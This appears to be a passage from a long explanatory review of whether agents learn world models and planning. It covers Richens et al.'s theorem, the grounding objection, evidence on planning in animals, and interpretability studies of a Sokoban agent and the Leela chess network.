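In this method, the experimenter offers the agent a bet. Suppose a stiff switch works half the time, so P = 0.5, and the agent will pull it five times. It can press a red button first and aim for at most k successes, or press a green button first and aim for more than k. When k is 1, the red option has a 19% chance and the green option 81%, so a competent agent presses green. When k is 3, the chances are reversed and it presses red. When k is 2, both options have a 50% chance. The experimenter raises k from 0 and notes where the agent first presses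 red, which will be at 2 or 3. Dividing that number by the five attempts gives an estimate for P of 0.4 or 0.6. The experimenter only needs to see the first button press for each bet and doesn't have to touch the switch.

A goal with five attempts has a depth of 11, because the button counts as one sub-goal and each attempt adds two, pulling the switch and getting the required result. In general, N attempts give a depth of n = 2N + 1. The proof first bounds the error by √[P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))]. Replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem's formula above.

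For P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

| Goal depth | Attempts | Largest error if δ = 0.2 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 251 | 125 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

With a failure rate of 0.2, the estimate could lie anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 at depth 11, but only from 0.45 to 0.55 at depth 251. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error bound at depth 11 is 0.71, which is uninformative because an estimate of a 50% chance can't be off by more than 0.5. But at depth 251, even this agent must have learned the probability to within 0.14. For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper.

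The agent can be much less precise about rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at depth 251 with a failure rate of 0.2 is also about 0.01, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For the agents with the most experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 with goals up to depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. The method recovered a model from the agents' behaviour even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about competence. But these agents chose their actions using an explicit world model, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent without a built-in model will learn one.

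### Agents that look only one step ahead

The result is different for *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals they must reach immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal without revealing anything about any transition probability.

To act optimally, a myopic agent only needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants. Suppose one lever opens a door 90% of the time and another 80%. Pulling the first lever is correct, but it would also be correct if the chances were 2% and 1%. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the chance of success, so an observer can't work out that chance from the choice.

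Deeper goals require the agent to compare the combined probabilities of several events. An agent choosing between succeeding on one attempt and failing on all of five attempts needs to know roughly how likely success is, not just which lever is better. This supports the view that multi-step goals matter more than physical content.

However, depth isn't quite the same as horizon. "Reach the far side of the maze eventually" has a depth of 1 because it is a single sub-goal, even if it takes a thousand moves. The first theorem gives no useful bound at depth 1, and the result about myopic agents covers only goals that must be reached at the next step, so neither result is useful for a single distant goal.

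### From having a model to using it

The theorem assumes the agent is already competent at deep goals. It doesn't show that any kind of training produces such an agent, so Ngo's hard paths hypothesis could still be true. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning to do well on varied tasks would force an agent to develop a model, and that animals may not have needed complex social lives or uncertain food supplies to develop one. That depends on whether training or evolution rewarded success at such tasks.

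The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes some of the best examples of planning. Some moves in Sokoban and chess are irreversible, so these games fit the theorem only if restarting counts as part of the environment.

More importantly, an agent can hold a world model without searching through it. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A very large table listing the right first action for every goal could satisfy the theorem. An observer could reconstruct the transition probabilities from the table, even though the agent only looks up entries.

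The goals in the proof also require little planning. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that after its first choice, an agent can do as well as possible on them by moving at random. There is no time limit, so random moves will eventually bring it back to the switch as often as it needs. The agent only has to reason about its first button press, when it judges which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make this extension of the theorem false.

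Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't see the full state, as long as the failure rate is below one half. A capable agent that acts partly at random must therefore still learn about its environment, though the bound on the error is looser. Cifuentes also showed that for deterministic agents, goals with two alternatives are enough, whereas the original proof used goals with a very large number of alternatives.

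In the extension to limited sight, an optimal agent must know how the hidden world works even if every state looks identical. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world at all. Likewise, a system that succeeds at goals stated purely in terms of text might need a good model of the text it will see but only a much poorer one of the things the text describes.

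### The grounding objection

A critic can accept that planning requires a world model and still deny that reading can provide one. On this view, words get their meaning from a connection to things the system has seen or handled. A system without that connection can write something that looks like a plan, but it can't predict what the steps would do.

The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made this kind of objection in 2022. They wrote that language models have no stable body or lasting world, so their "knowledge begins and ends with more words" (quoted in Chalmers, 2024, *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*). But LeCun doesn't seem to think a physical body is necessary. Tan and Jaiswal say his work on world models makes little or no mention of embodiment as a requirement for human-level AI.

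Tan and Jaiswal do require embodiment, which they define as engaging with an environment through sensing and movement. They allow the environment to be virtual, so a simulated physical world would qualify. They argue that even abstract plans have to respect physical limits. For example, a system can't plan a route through a building unless it understands which routes are feasible, which depends on things like ceiling height and how much weight the floors can bear.

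They also argue that a sentence is only one interpretation of reality and leaves most of it out. "Pork belly can be eaten" is true only if somebody has cleaned and cooked it and the eater has no allergy or religious objection. A written list of every exception would be too long to use. Explanations of when a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depend on other people having eaten similar bananas without harm.

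These examples show that a planner needs to know a great deal about whatever it plans for, but not that it has to get this knowledge through its own body. A system can read ceiling heights and floor loads from a building plan, and the banana example relies on other people's experience, which text can pass on. Tan and Jaiswal accept that some human-level intellectual abilities don't require embodiment. Part of their essay is about what would convince observers that a machine has general intelligence, which is a separate question from how the machine came to plan. When they cite language models' poor common sense, they are describing the models of 2023.

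### Thinkers without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers addresses the most general form of the objection, the claim that nothing can think unless it has at some point been able to sense. He considers a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. If such a being is possible, the claim is false.

Chalmers imagines a being that thinks only about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. We can apparently conceive of this being without contradiction, which he takes as good evidence that it is possible unless someone can identify an obstacle. He considers several possible obstacles, including the theories that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience and that all thinking partly consists of processes in the body. In each case, he finds it plausible that some thought depends on the senses or the body, but he finds much less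 support for the claim that all thought does, which would be needed to rule out such a being.

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have the concepts of number, object, cause, law and chance, though it couldn't fully grasp what red looks like or what walking is, and it might understand space only as a mathematical structure. His paper is about thought in general, but these concepts seem to be enough for simple planning. To solve the puzzle that turns 3 into 10, a planner has to represent numbers, know what each move does to them, and compare the results of different sequences of moves. A mathematical understanding of space would also be enough to compare the lengths of two routes on a map.

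Chalmers adds language to produce a *pure thinker/talker*, which is closer to a language model. Such a being could think about Obama himself after reading that he came from Hawaii and was president of the United States, because the people who wrote those sentences had a connection to him. Chalmers also cites studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, which found that models trained on text about colours or spatial directions represent the relations among them in much the same way as models that also process images. He notes that the text-only and image-trained versions of the 2023 model GPT-4 got equal or very similar scores on most standardised tests. These results suggest that text carries much of the structure a planner would need, but they don't measure planning.

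Chalmers calls his case a brisk overview and doesn't claim that language models think. He argues that thinkers without senses are possible, but the dispute about environments is over what training produces. He thinks it very likely that a human born without any functioning senses would never develop the ability to think. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still hold that a network needs something like sensory experience to become a planner.

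### Watching and acting

Part of the objection holds even if thinking doesn't require senses, because a learner that only observes can draw wrong conclusions about what actions do. Suppose a model reads the records of 200 patients, 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill. Doctors gave a drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones.

| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without it |
|---|---|---|
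| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, but patients who took it died more often overall because doctors mostly gave it to the sickest. A model that had learned only the overall pattern would predict the records reasonably well but advise against the drug. If the model could give the drug to randomly chosen patients, the results would show that the drug helps.

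Vision wouldn't solve this problem, since a camera in the hospital would record the same misleading pattern. The learner needs information about what happens when somebody intervenes. Text contains a lot of this, because people write up clinical trials, repairs and failed experiments. Those who expect planning to arise from text alone must assume that enough of these results are written down and that a model learns from them through next-token prediction. Critics can reply that many everyday results are too obvious for anyone to record.

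A model can also act to get the missing information without a physical world. With a code interpreter, for example, it can change one line of a program, run it again and see whether the error goes away.

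## What does animal evolution suggest about the surroundings that reward planning?

Comparing animals can show which physical surroundings reward planning, but not whether planning could arise without a physical world, because every animal acts in one. If planning helps on a savanna but not on a coral reef, space and objects alone can't explain the difference, because both places have plenty of each.

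Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, proposed that planning became more useful when vertebrates moved onto land about 380 million years ago. Light travels much further through air than through water. By their estimate, an eye 20 millimetres across, slightly smaller than a human eye, can pick out a black disk 30 centimetres wide from about 800 metres away through air in daylight, but from only 7.5 metres in coastal water. Seeing a predator from further away gives an animal time to consider what to do instead of only reacting at the last moment, and plants and uneven ground give it more options.

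### Prey on a grid

Mugan and MacIver tested the idea in a simulation. A prey animal starts at the middle of one edge of a 15 × 15 grid and has to reach safety at the middle of the opposite edge, at least 14 moves away. It can move one cell north, south, east or west. A predator starts at a random position and is on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It heads for the prey 75% of the time and otherwise moves at random.

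In the first set of trials, the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. In the second, obstacles blocked movement and were the only limit on how far the prey could see. The second set used 200 random layouts, 20 at each of ten levels of clutter.

One kind of prey planned before each move, using a version of Monte Carlo tree search to simulate sequences of its own moves and the predator's likely responses, up to a limit of 5,000 states. If it couldn't see the predator, it simulated several places where the predator might be. With four options at each step, looking six moves ahead already means 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences, so the prey could plan less than halfway to safety.

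The other kind of prey relied on habit. It picked from a set of paths that had previously brought the planner to safety, favouring those that had worked well, and followed the chosen path to the end whatever the predator did.

Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by its entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of cells that contain an obstacle. Entropy is 0 for an empty grid and rises to 1 when obstacles fill half the cells. The cell counts below follow from this formula.

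| Clutter | Entropy | Obstacles in 225 cells | Survival of planning and habit prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.0–0.3 | 0–12 | No significant difference |
| Middling | 0.4–0.6 | 18–33 | Clearly higher for planning |
| Dense | 0.7–0.9 | 43–71 | No significant difference |

Average prey survival was roughly 10% or lower on the empty grid and at most about 45% with clutter, even for the best planner.

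The successful paths help explain the pattern. On open grids, the planner nearly always escaped by keeping to the edges, so replaying an old escape worked about as well as planning a new one. Dense clutter left few routes. With moderate clutter, the planner hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth out of sight and lured the predator away from the route to safety. The right moment for each move depended on the predator's position, so no stored path worked reliably.

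Clutter helped prey that planned only if they could also see far. In the layouts with the most varied escape routes, Mugan and MacIver cut the planning prey's sight to between one and five cells. These prey then did no better than prey that acted from habit with full sight, because they often planned as if the predator were somewhere it wasn't.

They also built a hybrid that followed stored paths in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when it entered well-connected ones, where many routes meet. Its survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned. Planning therefore seems to help mostly at particular points in a journey.

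The researchers sorted the grids by how uneven the gaps between obstacles were, so that they could compare them to real habitats. Planning had a significant advantage only in the group that resembled land, and within that group mainly in grids with patches of open and closed ground, like a savanna. The match to real habitats is loose, because the range given for land overlaps with the range for reefs, salt marshes and dense seagrass. Not every land habitat rewards planning, either. The text accompanying MacIver Lab's *A game that illustrates some key ideas in our new work*, an online version of the chase, lists jungle alongside open water and coral reef as places that favour reacting over planning.

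### Planning or just reacting?

The habit prey is a weak baseline for the planner, much like the agent that memorised "right, right, exit", because it doesn't respond to where the predator is now, as a good reactive policy would. Some of the planner's advantage at intermediate levels of clutter may therefore come from responding to the predator rather than from planning.

Such a policy would be feasible for a single layout. The empty grid has about 50,000 combinations of prey and predator positions, so a table with a value for each of the four moves would need about 200,000 numbers. A computer could learn these by trial and error, though on a cluttered grid the policy would also need a memory of where a hidden predator was last seen. But every new layout would require a new table, whereas a planner given the new map could use it at once. The simulation didn't test this advantage, because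 the habit prey had a separate store of paths for each layout.

Another of Mugan and MacIver's comparisons partly addresses the objection. On the cluttered grids, they varied how many states the planner imagined, from 100 to 5,000. All these planners respond to the predator before every move, so they differ only in how much they search. The extra search raised survival most at intermediate levels of clutter, which suggests that looking ahead helps there in a way that reacting alone does not. But a planner that searches little may do worse than the best reactive policy, so it is unclear how much better planning is than that policy.

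The result for open water has a different weakness. At least nine in ten prey die there whatever they do, so a better method could improve survival only slightly. The similar escape paths are therefore better evidence than the similar survival rates that planning was unnecessary there.

The planner also started with a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator moves. Mugan and MacIver gave it both to separate the value of planning from the difficulty of learning about the surroundings. Their simulation therefore estimates how much planning helps an animal that already has a good world model, but not how likely evolution is to produce such an animal. They acknowledge that no brain could plausibly run their search as written, but they expect more efficient methods that plan through subgoals to come close to its performance.

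More complexity isn't always better, because a planner can only use a complicated situation if parts of it are predictable. If the predator moved completely at random, even an accurate model of it would be of little use for planning. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024) describe a similar tension in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*. One body of theory holds that cognition evolved to cope with complex, changing environments, and another holds that it exploits regularities in them.

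The simulated grid has no gravity, momentum or materials, only connected cells and obstacles that block the view. The results therefore support the view that the structure of the task matters more than realistic physics. They don't show how much opponents matter, because every trial included one.

### Rats and mice in mazes

Experiments with live animals can test whether complexity has a similar effect on planners that nobody programmed. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reviews many such experiments. In one classic design, a rat learns to work for food, and the experimenters then make the food unappealing by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride. Extensively trained rats often keep performing the action anyway, much as an agent with stored values keeps heading for an exit that has lost its reward. If the experimenters disrupt the dorsolateral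 striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the rats' actions remain sensitive to the food's lower value.

Animals generally seem to plan early in a task and rely more on habit as they gain experience. Planning is useful when the best action keeps changing or the animal has had little time to learn it. Even in a complicated maze, planning helps a rat only for the first few days if it runs the maze the same way every day.

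Redish's laboratory at the University of Minnesota studies the switch between the two with a maze that has a left and a right turn. The experimenters reward left turns, right turns or strict alternation, and they change the rule without warning. A practised rat runs smoothly along the same path. After a change, it pauses at the junction and looks one way and then the other, until it has learned the new rule. Psychologists call this *vicarious trial and error*. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, it occurs across mammals, including humans, and mostly when a choice is hard.

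Brain recordings support the interpretation that these rats are considering their options. The *hippocampus*, a region important for memory and navigation, contains cells that each fire when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat pauses at a junction, the cells for places further along the maze can fire in sequence, even though the rat hasn't moved. Like a probe on a neural network, such a recording can show that the animal represents a possible path, but not that it compares paths.

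Mugan, Hoffman and Redish (2024), in *Environmental complexity modulates information processing and the balance between decision-making systems*, recorded brain activity in rats searching for food under changing rules in mazes of varying complexity. In more complex mazes, the rats behaved more variably and their hippocampal sequences were longer. A conference abstract on the work, Mugan (2024), *Hippocampal, dorsal striatal, and medial prefrontal cortical computations depend on maze complexity*, reports that activity in the dorsolateral striatum that marked the task as a single routine was strongest in simple mazes. In complex mazes, activity there marked several boundaries at intermediate decision points. This would be consistent with an animal that plans at junctions and runs on habit between them, like the hybrid prey on the grid.

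The researchers also suppressed activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and the rats then deliberated less and adapted worse to new rules. This shows that the region contributes to flexible choice, but suppressing a whole region disrupts much else, so the test is cruder than overwriting one plan with another. The mazes contained no predator, so their complexity affected these signals even without an opponent.

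Other experiments included a chase. In *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*, Lai, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) had a robot pursue mice and blow puffs of air at them. When the robot and obstacles were present, the mice took more varied paths and paused more often. During these pauses, they peeked around obstacles and lured the robot into positions that made escape easier. The simulated planner had used similar tactics, although a mouse might also learn them by trial and error. In *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning*, Espinosa, Wink and colleagues (2022) showed that a planner running in real time could evade as well as mice do. The original search needed about two hours of computing for each trial in a cluttered environment, so good evasion evidently requires less calculation.

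Mice also navigate flexibly when nothing is chasing them. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, the mice ran through a raised, reconfigurable maze to a goal that moved on every trial. They showed knowledge of the layout in their first session and tended to choose turns that shortened the route, even when the goal lay in a different direction. This behaviour is consistent with planning, but the study does not establish the mechanism behind it.

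### Fish, reptiles and spiders

Fish navigate better than one might expect if long sight and patchy land reward planning, since fish should then plan little. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (Osvath and Johansson, 2024) describes bony fish that reach a goal from different starting points and may take shortcuts and unfamiliar routes. Damage to the fish's counterpart of the hippocampus severely impairs these abilities.

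A fish could use a map without planning, either to keep track of where it is or to swim toward the goal. Mugan and MacIver note that most studies of underwater predators describe reactive behaviour, and they mention triggerfish hunting and the joint hunting of moray eels and groupers as rare exceptions. *Leaning left*, a later experiment on a coral-reef fish, found that fish from more complex surroundings took longer to decide when landmarks conflicted with a turn they had learned. They may have been weighing the conflicting cues, but the experiment didn't test whether they compared future routes.

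Reptiles and amphibians live on land but show less evidence of planning than mammals and birds do. Osvath and Johansson note that amphibian brains still resemble, in several ways, those of the fish from which land vertebrates descend. They think animals could take full advantage of land only after they could travel widely and keep themselves warm. Warm-blooded animals have at least 20 times as many neurons as comparable reptiles and use about 20 times as much energy, so they need far more food. A remembered map, combined with the ability to simulate a search, helps them find it.

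This explanation emphasises foraging, which can reward planning without a predator or any other opponent. Mugan and MacIver partly agree, because they think planning probably first evolved in calmer situations than a chase, such as when an early mammal used smells to find its way around new territory. Dodging predators across patchy ground would later have favoured a faster, more flexible kind of planning.

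They offer three possible reasons why reptiles seem to plan less. Researchers may not have studied them enough, their eyes may be too close to the ground to see over grass and shrubs, or planning may take more computation than their brains can manage. The computation needed grows steeply, since planning seven moves ahead in the grid instead of six multiplies the number of sequences by four. Planning can therefore fail to evolve even in surroundings that reward it, as in Ngo's hard paths hypothesis.

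Mammals and birds share a cold-blooded ancestor that lived about 325 million years ago, and they evolved many of their advanced brain functions separately. Separate origins are more informative than human history alone, because any history that humans can study as their own must include whatever led to humans. But both groups live largely on land, are warm-blooded and need a lot of food, so comparing them can't show which of these traits mattered most.

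Jumping spiders are cold-blooded and have tiny brains, yet Mugan and MacIver cite evidence that they plan while stalking other spiders, which usually stay still in their webs. Jumping spiders see about 50 times as much fine detail as a typical insect. Their example supports the link between good vision and planning, but it weakens the idea that planning requires a large, warm brain or prey that keeps moving. Octopuses and their relatives see even more sharply and behave in complex ways, but Mugan and MacIver knew of no measurements of their planning abilities.

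### From places to abstract relations

The brain systems that animals use for navigation also handle other information. *Leveraging place field repetition to understand positional versus nonpositional inputs* lists earlier findings of hippocampal cells that respond to smells, tones, textures and tastes. These responses might only add details to places on a map, so they don't show that the brain maps abstract relations.

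Constantinescu and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2016. They trained people on pictures of birds that differed in neck length and leg length. These two lengths can be treated as the axes of a map, so a bird whose shape changes moves across the map. When people navigate physical space, brain scans can show a signal that varies with their direction of movement and repeats every 60 degrees. The researchers found the same kind of pattern when people followed changes in the birds' shape. The scans suggest that a code used for physical space can also organise relations unrelated to location, though they don't show people using it to plan.

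This evidence can support either side of the dispute about environments. Mugan and MacIver suggest that circuits for spatial planning may have evolved first and later taken on tasks such as making tools and dealing with other members of a group. On this account, physical surroundings produced the ability, even though it is now used for other tasks too. But if the same code can represent both places and bird shapes, it depends on relations between things, which a proof or a program also has.

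The order in which the abilities evolved doesn't decide the question for artificial systems. Every animal brain studied so far evolved from a long line of ancestors that had to find their way around. A network trained only on proofs inherits no circuits for navigation, so it would have to develop any comparable representation from the proofs.

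## Do agents trained on board games and grid puzzles learn to plan?

Unlike animals, networks can learn a board game or grid puzzle from scratch, and researchers can read and change every number inside a network. The best-studied cases are Sokoban and chess. Neither involves gravity, momentum or materials, so a network that learned to plan in either would show that planning can arise without realistic physics.

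### A Sokoban agent with no built-in planner

In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a model-free agent to play Sokoban. Its network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory that carries over from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation at the next move. The memory is a grid that matches the board, and each cell updates mainly from its own contents and those of its neighbours. The main version has three layers and makes three passes through them before each move.

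The agent learned by trial and error on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each with four boxes. After a billion steps of play, it solved 99% of test levels it had never seen, while other networks did less well.

| Network | What its designers built in | Test levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | Grid-shaped memory, repeated passes | 99% |
| ResNet | Many layers, no memory | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | Fewer layers, no memory | 92% |
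| I2A | A component that simulates future steps | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | Memory without a grid | 74% |
| Value iteration network | A structure that mirrors a classic planning algorithm | 56% |

Both networks with built-in planners did worse than the plain convolutional network, so a network can play well without one. But a solve rate doesn't show how a network solves the levels.

The effect of extra thinking time is better evidence of planning. The agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when it had up to ten extra steps to think before its first move. A smaller trained agent had failed each of these levels ten times in a row. A simpler memory network without the grid didn't improve with the extra steps.

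The number of training levels also mattered. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their own training levels than networks trained on more levels did of theirs. Guez and colleagues think a larger set contains enough easy levels for a network to have some early success and work up to harder ones. Besides making memorisation useless, variety may therefore ease the problem behind Ngo's hard paths hypothesis, which is that an agent that nearly always fails gets too little feedback to improve.

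### Reading the agent's plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent and looked for a plan inside it. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, so for each square they probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it.

Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a single square. It had 160 adjustable numbers, too few to solve the level itself. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input hardly improved its predictions, although it helped the control probes on the raw board a lot. The network had evidently stored each prediction at the square it concerned.

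Together, the predictions for all 64 squares form a map of arrows, which usually trace connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these maps develop over the first moves of a level. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and often several grew at once. The agent also revised its plans by replacing a blocked route or changing which target it would push a box to. When the experimenters forced the agent to stand still for five steps, which allowed 15 more passes, the arrows predicted what it later did increasingly accurately.

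The experimenters tested whether they could steer the agent onto a longer route. They built 25 levels with two walking routes and 25 with two routes for pushing a box, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 levels of each type. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent took the longer route and still solved the level.

| Layer changed | Long walk: trained probe | Long walk: random probe | Long push: trained probe | Long push: random probe |
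|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Signals from the trained probes worked much better than random signals of similar strength, though the random signals' results varied widely. The agent's arrows also changed to show the longer route, so the intervention seems to have altered the plan and not just the next step.

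Planning also appeared at about the same time as the behaviour it should explain. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose activations gave the clearest predictions also gained the most from extra thinking time.

They conclude that the agent's method strongly resembles *parallelized bidirectional search*, which extends several routes at once from both ends. Any world model in this network is implicit, because no separate component takes a position and a move and returns the next position. The arrows nevertheless reflect how boxes move and where walls stop them.

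### Walking in circles to gain time

A separate group, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, studied another DRC agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and was less sure that it searches. They noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. The plan they could read from the network grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared to 1.37 at similar moments in other games. When they made the agent stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The agent seems to have learned in training to delay when its plan wasn't ready.

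The delay helps most on levels that a greedy start makes unsolvable. On levels that the agent needed six extra steps to solve, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them.

Taufeeque and colleagues could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. They also tested interventions on difficult standard levels instead of handmade ones. Overwriting a box's planned direction changed the agent's action to match the new direction in 49% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously getting the box stuck.

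However, they distinguished having a plan from searching for one, which they defined as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in this sense. They found no signal for the value of each plan and no sign that it held several plans at once. Extra thinking time also didn't help more on levels where A\* had to examine more positions. The agent might therefore improve a single plan without comparing it with others.

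### How the network builds a route

Members of the same group later traced much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The network stores 96 numbers for each square, 32 in each of its three layers. Each of these numbers, taken across the whole board, forms a *channel*. They found that 59 of the channels hold the plan. In one of them, a high value on a square means that a box there will move right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

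The network begins a route by activating a few squares next to the boxes and targets. Learned connections then extend the route from these squares across the board, straight on or round a corner. The connection for "right" passes activity to the square on the right, where a box would end up if pushed right. This connection therefore encodes part of a world model, although the network was not explicitly trained to learn one.

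Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same connections carry these values back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this last step on a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, and the slightly stronger one soon eliminated the other. After the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Their 2024 work lacked this evidence that the agent represents alternatives at the same time.

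The agent compares routes crudely. The signal for a long route is no weaker than the signal for a short one, even though every extra step reduces the reward. The agent usually chooses the shorter route because it connects first. If a route grew by one square from each end per pass, for example, a four-square route would connect after two passes and an eight-square route after four. By then, the shorter route could already have suppressed the longer one. The researchers used this fact to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

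The agent therefore plans in a limited sense. It represents possible sequences of pushes, drops those that lead to an obstacle and favours those that reach a target sooner. But the mechanism does not add up rewards along each route, which is necessary to find the route worth 11 in the three-step example. The description of the mechanism is also incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels had no clear function. Its main parts also appeared in four other networks of the same design that started from different random numbers.

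### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess adds an opponent, and the best-studied chess network is much larger. It is part of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search algorithm written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search and studies only the network that suggests moves. This network takes a position, processes it once through 15 layers and gives each legal move a probability. Even without search, it had a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

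Researchers tested the chess network Leela on puzzles with one winning line. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The sacrifice makes sense only because of the rook move two turns later. If Leela finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the first move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They picked changes that altered Leela's choice of move but had little effect on a weaker network, because a simple rule of thumb probably wouldn't account for such changes. They then ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered position.

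Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square of the later move reduced the network's support for the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the effect of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move. Replacing that square's activations would, on average, lower a probability of 50% only to about 37%.

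They also found a component that moves information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its connections to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, cut support for the right move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing the component's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other components follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook and seem to compute what a piece could do from its future square.

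A simple probe on the trained network identified the correct move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on an untrained copy.

The puzzles were atypical. From 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. They also studied one line of play at a time, so they showed that Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one, but not that it compares different lines.

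### What later work confirmed and limited

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for this comparison in 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it considers both. Cruz also found signs that Leela considers the fifth move in a sequence and, much more weakly, the seventh, counting both players' moves.

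But the mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The component that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent immediately captures the piece that has just moved. When the first three moves all went to different squares, Cruz found no single component of this kind with a strong effect. Probes found some information about the opponent's replies, but disrupting the squares those replies went to had no significant direct effect when none of Leela's own moves went there too. A programmed chess search has to consider the opponent's replies explicitly, so Leela may be doing something more specialised.

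Leela can also find the right move and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the correct move at a middle layer but chose a wrong one at the end.

Look-ahead still worked in these positions. A probe could identify the correct later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. But most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers usually favoured a quieter move. When the researchers reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A general preference for safe play had apparently outweighed the result of looking ahead.

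Sandmann and colleagues checked whether training would have rewarded these safe moves by running the search that normally supplies Leela's training targets. The search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary positions, where safe moves are usually right. Leela's choice therefore depends on more than looking ahead, and finding a planning mechanism in a network isn't enough to predict its behavior.

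### Could a store of heuristics explain strong play?

A network could play chess well without planning by combining thousands of rules of thumb. For example, it might recognise a good knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, from the arrangement of the pieces without considering any later move.

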